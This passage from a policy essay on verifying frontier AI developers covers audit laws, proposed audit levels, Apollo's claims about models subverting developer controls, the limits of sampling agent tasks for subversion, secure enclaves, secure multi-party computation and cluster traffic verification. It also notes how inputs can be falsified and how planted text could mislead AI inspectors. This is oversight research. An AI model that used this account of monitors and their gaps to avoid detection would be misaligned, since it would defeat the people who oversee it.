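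Neither law requires a yearly outside audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required one from 2030, but the legislature dropped that provision. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closer. It is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are so few qualified evaluators, but it gives a company little reason to help train more.

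New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents. It bans materially false statements and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the regulator that fined Goldman Sachs over leaked supervisory documents. The office could become a capable intermediary, since the department already examines companies and keeps their information confidential, but the act doesn't require developers to admit resident examiners.

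None of the three laws measures research speed. The AI Act's Annex XI requires developers to document the computing used to train a model, which is different from the share of the company's experimental computing that its AI agents use. Article 2(8) also excludes research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. A developer that kept its best model only for its own researchers could therefore argue that the Act's duties for that model never began.

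California's law comes closest, because its summaries concern internal use. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company whose research had doubled in speed wouldn't have to report that unless its own assessment linked the acceleration to such an incident. A short amendment could fix this by requiring a few agreed measures of automation in the same confidential filing.

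### Proposals for an audit profession

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, borrows accountants' independence rules and proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, an audit lasts for a limited time and depends heavily on what the company supplies. At the second, auditors get more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels need further technical research.

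The levels would help readers see that not every "independent audit" means the same thing. A first-level audit of Larkfield could confirm the calculations in its job log and still miss the rented cluster. An auditor at a higher level would also check with the cloud providers. The OpenAI pilots are roughly at the first level, which is reasonable for a start but doesn't justify confidence that nothing is missing.

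For especially sensitive material, the paper suggests clean rooms, secure settings where auditors can work with a company's secrets without taking copies away. The census data centers work similarly, but the Census Bureau runs them.

Apollo starts from the conclusions a developer needs to support. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a company should be able to make with confidence:

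1. Training didn't encourage the model to subvert its developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The evaluator then works out what evidence each claim needs and asks for access on that basis. This gives both sides something definite to negotiate and makes it immediately clear when the access is too narrow. For example, access to one part of one model's training can't support a claim about internal use.

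The third claim is very hard to check by sampling. Suppose OpenAI's agents completed 10 million tasks in a year, and Apollo read a random 3,000 of them and found no subversion. Apollo could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one task in 1,000 involved an attempt at subversion, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. There could still have been about 10,000 attempts. To support the word "never", Apollo would need automatic monitoring of every task and good evidence that the monitoring works. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, and both depend on a complete record of what the agents did.

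The method could also work for AI R&D automation if developers and evaluators agreed on narrow claims, such as one about the agents' share of experimental chip-hours. Cotra objects that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. This objection applies to broader claims, though requiring companies to write them down in advance might make them less vague.

The proposals differ most on how to fund assessors. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies they assess, which protects their independence but limits the profession to what donors will support. Brundage and colleagues want a much larger profession, and therefore a new way to pay for it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint the experts itself. Other income can also create conflicts of interest. Apollo's website advertises a monitoring product, Watcher, and if a developer bought it, Apollo could end up judging whether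 its own product worked. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire is independent, but an assessor that might sell itself to a developer has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

Brundage and colleagues favour accreditation by a supervised nonprofit like the PCAOB in accounting. Transluce relies for now on disclosure, and will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can then judge the access it had, but nobody is responsible for stopping a bad evaluator. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits.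 That defence would make companies much keener to be audited, but it would also tempt them to look for the most lenient certifier, as Countrywide looked for a more lenient bank regulator.

There is less agreement about who may publish. Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, though OpenAI can ask for redactions and see a draft of Transluce's in advance. Experts appointed by the Commission would report to it, and Article 78 would bind them to secrecy, so Europeans might learn less from a compulsory evaluation than Americans learn from a voluntary one. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can. A law could compel access and also guarantee the evaluator a public summary that the developer could correct but not veto. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed the problem makes sense when a finding, such as a hole in the monitoring, would help an attacker. There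 is little reason to delay a figure on the pace of research, because the company has nothing to repair and the figure becomes less useful every week.

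## Computing results without anyone seeing the data

Most of the intermediaries described so far rely on people to read the confidential data, and on laws, oaths or contracts to stop them from disclosing it. Some researchers would rather have a program read the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that an inspector may remember anything they happen to see, whereas both sides can examine every byte of a program and confirm that it releases only the agreed answer. The chemical inspectors' blinded instruments work on a similar principle.

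The two main methods are secure enclaves, which bring the data into one sealed computer, and secure multi-party computation, which computes results without bringing the raw data together.

### A sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops.

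The parties also need to know which program will use their data. The chip computes and signs a *hash* of the enclave's software. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the software. Each party can build the same software from its source code, compute the hash and check that the two hashes match.

Suppose an intermediary wants to know whether agents used more than half of Larkfield's experimental chip-hours:

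1. The two sides agree on a short program that reads a job log, adds up the hours and outputs only "yes" or "no".
2. Both check that the enclave's signed hash matches this program.
3. Larkfield encrypts its log and sends it to the enclave.
4. The program outputs its answer, and the enclave shuts down.

The intermediary never sees the log, and Larkfield knows that only one word about it has left the enclave.

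This is harder if the program contains secrets, as code for running an AI model often does. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### A total from random shares

Secure multi-party computation works without a sealed computer. Suppose developers A, B and C hold figures of 60, 37 and 3 and want to learn only the total. Each splits its figure into three shares, picking the first two at random from 0 to 999 and choosing the third so that the last three digits of the shares' sum equal its figure.

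| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum | Last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 60 | 412 | 871 | 777 | 2,060 | 060 |
| B's figure, 37 | 305 | 948 | 784 | 2,037 | 037 |
| C's figure, 3 | 690 | 126 | 187 | 1,003 | 003 |
| Column total, last three digits | 407 | 945 | 748 | 2,100 | **100** |

Each developer keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the others. It then adds up the shares in its own column and announces the last three digits of the sum. The three announced numbers, 407, 945 and 748, add up to 2,100, and the last three digits of that give the total, 100.

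B learns nothing about A's figure from the 871 it received, because A's other two shares could bring the sum to any number from 0 to 999. Cryptographers have extended the method to other calculations, though most need far more messages than a sum does.

Employers in Boston have used a version of this on real payroll data for about a decade. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains that each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals and sends the disguised totals to the university. Each company sends the random numbers separately to an independent third party, which adds them up across companies and gives the university only the sums. The university can then work out the overall pay gap without learning any one company's payroll. Massachusetts has chosen the system for a new law that requires employers with 100 or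 more staff to submit wage data.

The university and the third party could recover every company's figures if they pooled what they held, so companies still have to trust the two not to collude. That is easier than trusting one institution with everything. AI developers could similarly split their figures between, say, a university and a government statistics office.

### The trials so far

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests.

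A researcher wrote the test program using made-up versions of the model and the data. Staff at the two organisations reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran it on the model and the five rows of data. Only the researcher who started the run received the result. Neither organisation had to hand its model or data to the other, although the researcher could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

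The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the program and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run.

The trial used a public model and public data, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms, although Harack describes it as using "private data from multiple organizations". Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and run it, but not that either would trust the enclave with something valuable.

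In a 2026 trial, Google let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, with prompts that Google couldn't see. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to keeping an exam paper from the student, since a developer that sees the prompts might later train a model on them. The groups were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed. According to OpenMined, neither group saw the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

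This time both sides had real secrets, but the evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. They couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with only public components would have taken too much work, and AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from a dishonest cloud provider, and here the provider was also the company that mustn't see the prompts.

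Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that such methods needed to become much more efficient before they could handle the most advanced models. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5% and think that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. Both may be right, because the Gemini trial used a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. A job log is a long table, so the technology can probably already compute Larkfield's chip-hours from it, even if it can't yet handle the company's best model.

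In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study ways to evaluate AI while the data, models or tests stay confidential. The research will inform voluntary standards, including for measuring how much AI raises productivity, which is close to the question about AI R&D automation. But the agreement doesn't give CAISI a right to any developer's records.

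### Whether the inputs are true

Neither method checks whether the inputs are true. If developer C enters 30 instead of 3, the total comes out as 127 and the others can't tell. C can subtract the extra 27 to get the real total of 100, so it misleads only its rivals. Larkfield could delete half of the agents' jobs from its log before sending it to the enclave. The answer would still carry a genuine chip's signature, which might lead people to trust it more than they should.

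One remedy is to sign records where they originate. The software that schedules jobs on Larkfield's cluster could sign each entry as the job starts and immediately send the intermediary a hash of the entry. If Larkfield rewrote its March records in June, the hashes would no longer match. But a signature proves only that nobody has changed the entry since the job started. If managers had told staff to label agents' experiments as "evaluation", the scheduler would still sign the false label.

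A more ambitious proposal is to record what the computers actually send and receive. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds this into a complete design, meant for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China:

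1. The taps compute hashes of all the traffic and send only these to the verifier. The traffic itself stays on the site.
2. The developer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of what each part was for.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must enter the matching records into a sealed computing facility on the site.
4. The facility contains three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the records against the hashes and reruns the AI computation.
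5. If all three agree, a very short verdict leaves the facility.

If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the cause might be a technical fault. Results can differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. The developer therefore has to record details such as the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips processed together.

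Random challenges make it risky to lie often. If Larkfield misdescribed 1% of its workloads, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Cankaya argues that this favours the verifier, since a cheat who wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time. But the deterrent also depends on the consequences of getting caught, and a company with a voluntary contract may have little to lose.

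The full system is still a working draft. The table shows how far its main parts have got, according to Cankaya.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products; Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange | Tests of a version built for parties that distrust each other |
| Filters that remove hidden messages from traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A hardwired version that is harder to tamper with |
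| Exact reruns of AI computations | A proof of concept on a small language model | Greater speed |
| Memory checks, which fill a machine with random data to show that it holds nothing else | Early experiments | A demonstration that response times can distinguish one server's memory from another's |
| Sealed computing facility | Simpler systems for checking nuclear warheads | The facility itself |

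Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private data behind it. In one system that Cankaya cites, proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one graphics chip. At that rate, 300 proofs would take about 67 hours.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) says that verifying what happens in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. That seems plausible for the computing itself, but the purpose of a computation is harder to verify. A rerun can show that Larkfield trained a model for six hours, but not whether an agent or a person decided the experiment was worth running. Cankaya suggests having AI inspectors read the records inside the facility and judge such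 questions, but acknowledges that a developer might plant text in the records to mislead them.

Taps also can't detect a cluster that nobody has declared to the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues treat undeclared computers as outside the scope of their work. To find the cluster that Larkfield rents, someone would still have to ask the cloud providers. The compute balance borrowed from nuclear accounting also misses undeclared clusters.

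### What people still have to trust

Harack accepts that present enclaves may not withstand a determined attack by a great power, but thinks they are good enough for commercial AI. Enclaves can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits found several flaws that undermined the privacy of WhatsApp's enclave system, which Meta fixed before launch (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). For AI developers, an enclave that erases its data after each run still looks safer than a regulator's email system like the OCC's, where an intruder could read old messages for well over a year.

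Cankaya's design avoids relying on any one manufacturer, because there is no accepted way to prove that a chip is free of hidden flaws. But it needs guards, cameras and inspections to make sure nobody bypasses the taps. These measures might be worthwhile for a treaty between rival states, but they are probably excessive for a quarterly report on chip-hours.

Hiding the inputs also doesn't make the answer safe to publish. B can still subtract its own figure from the total, just as it could if a statistician had done the sum. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022), prompted by the Boston project, studies how much an average salary reveals about the individual salaries behind it. The Massachusetts system now adds a little noise to its results, according to Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*.

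An enclave could run the statisticians' p-percent test before releasing anything, which would protect the figures without any official seeing them. However, a refusal to release a total would itself suggest that one or two developers dominate it. The program would also need to keep a record of its earlier answers, as the Census Bureau does.

The most serious limitation of this method for studying AI R&D automation is that a program computes only what people told it to compute. It wouldn't investigate why a new label had appeared in Larkfield's log in March, as a person could by asking an engineer. METR's study of Anthropic relied on about fifteen interviews as well as data, and some of its best evidence concerned things an outsider might not have known to ask about.

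An embedded evaluator could spend a few weeks learning how Larkfield records its experiments, then write a program that answers one yes-or-no question about them every week. Larkfield would reveal at most 52 answers a year, and the evaluator wouldn't need constant access to the log. But the evaluator would have to return regularly to check that the program was still reading the real log and that the question was still useful.
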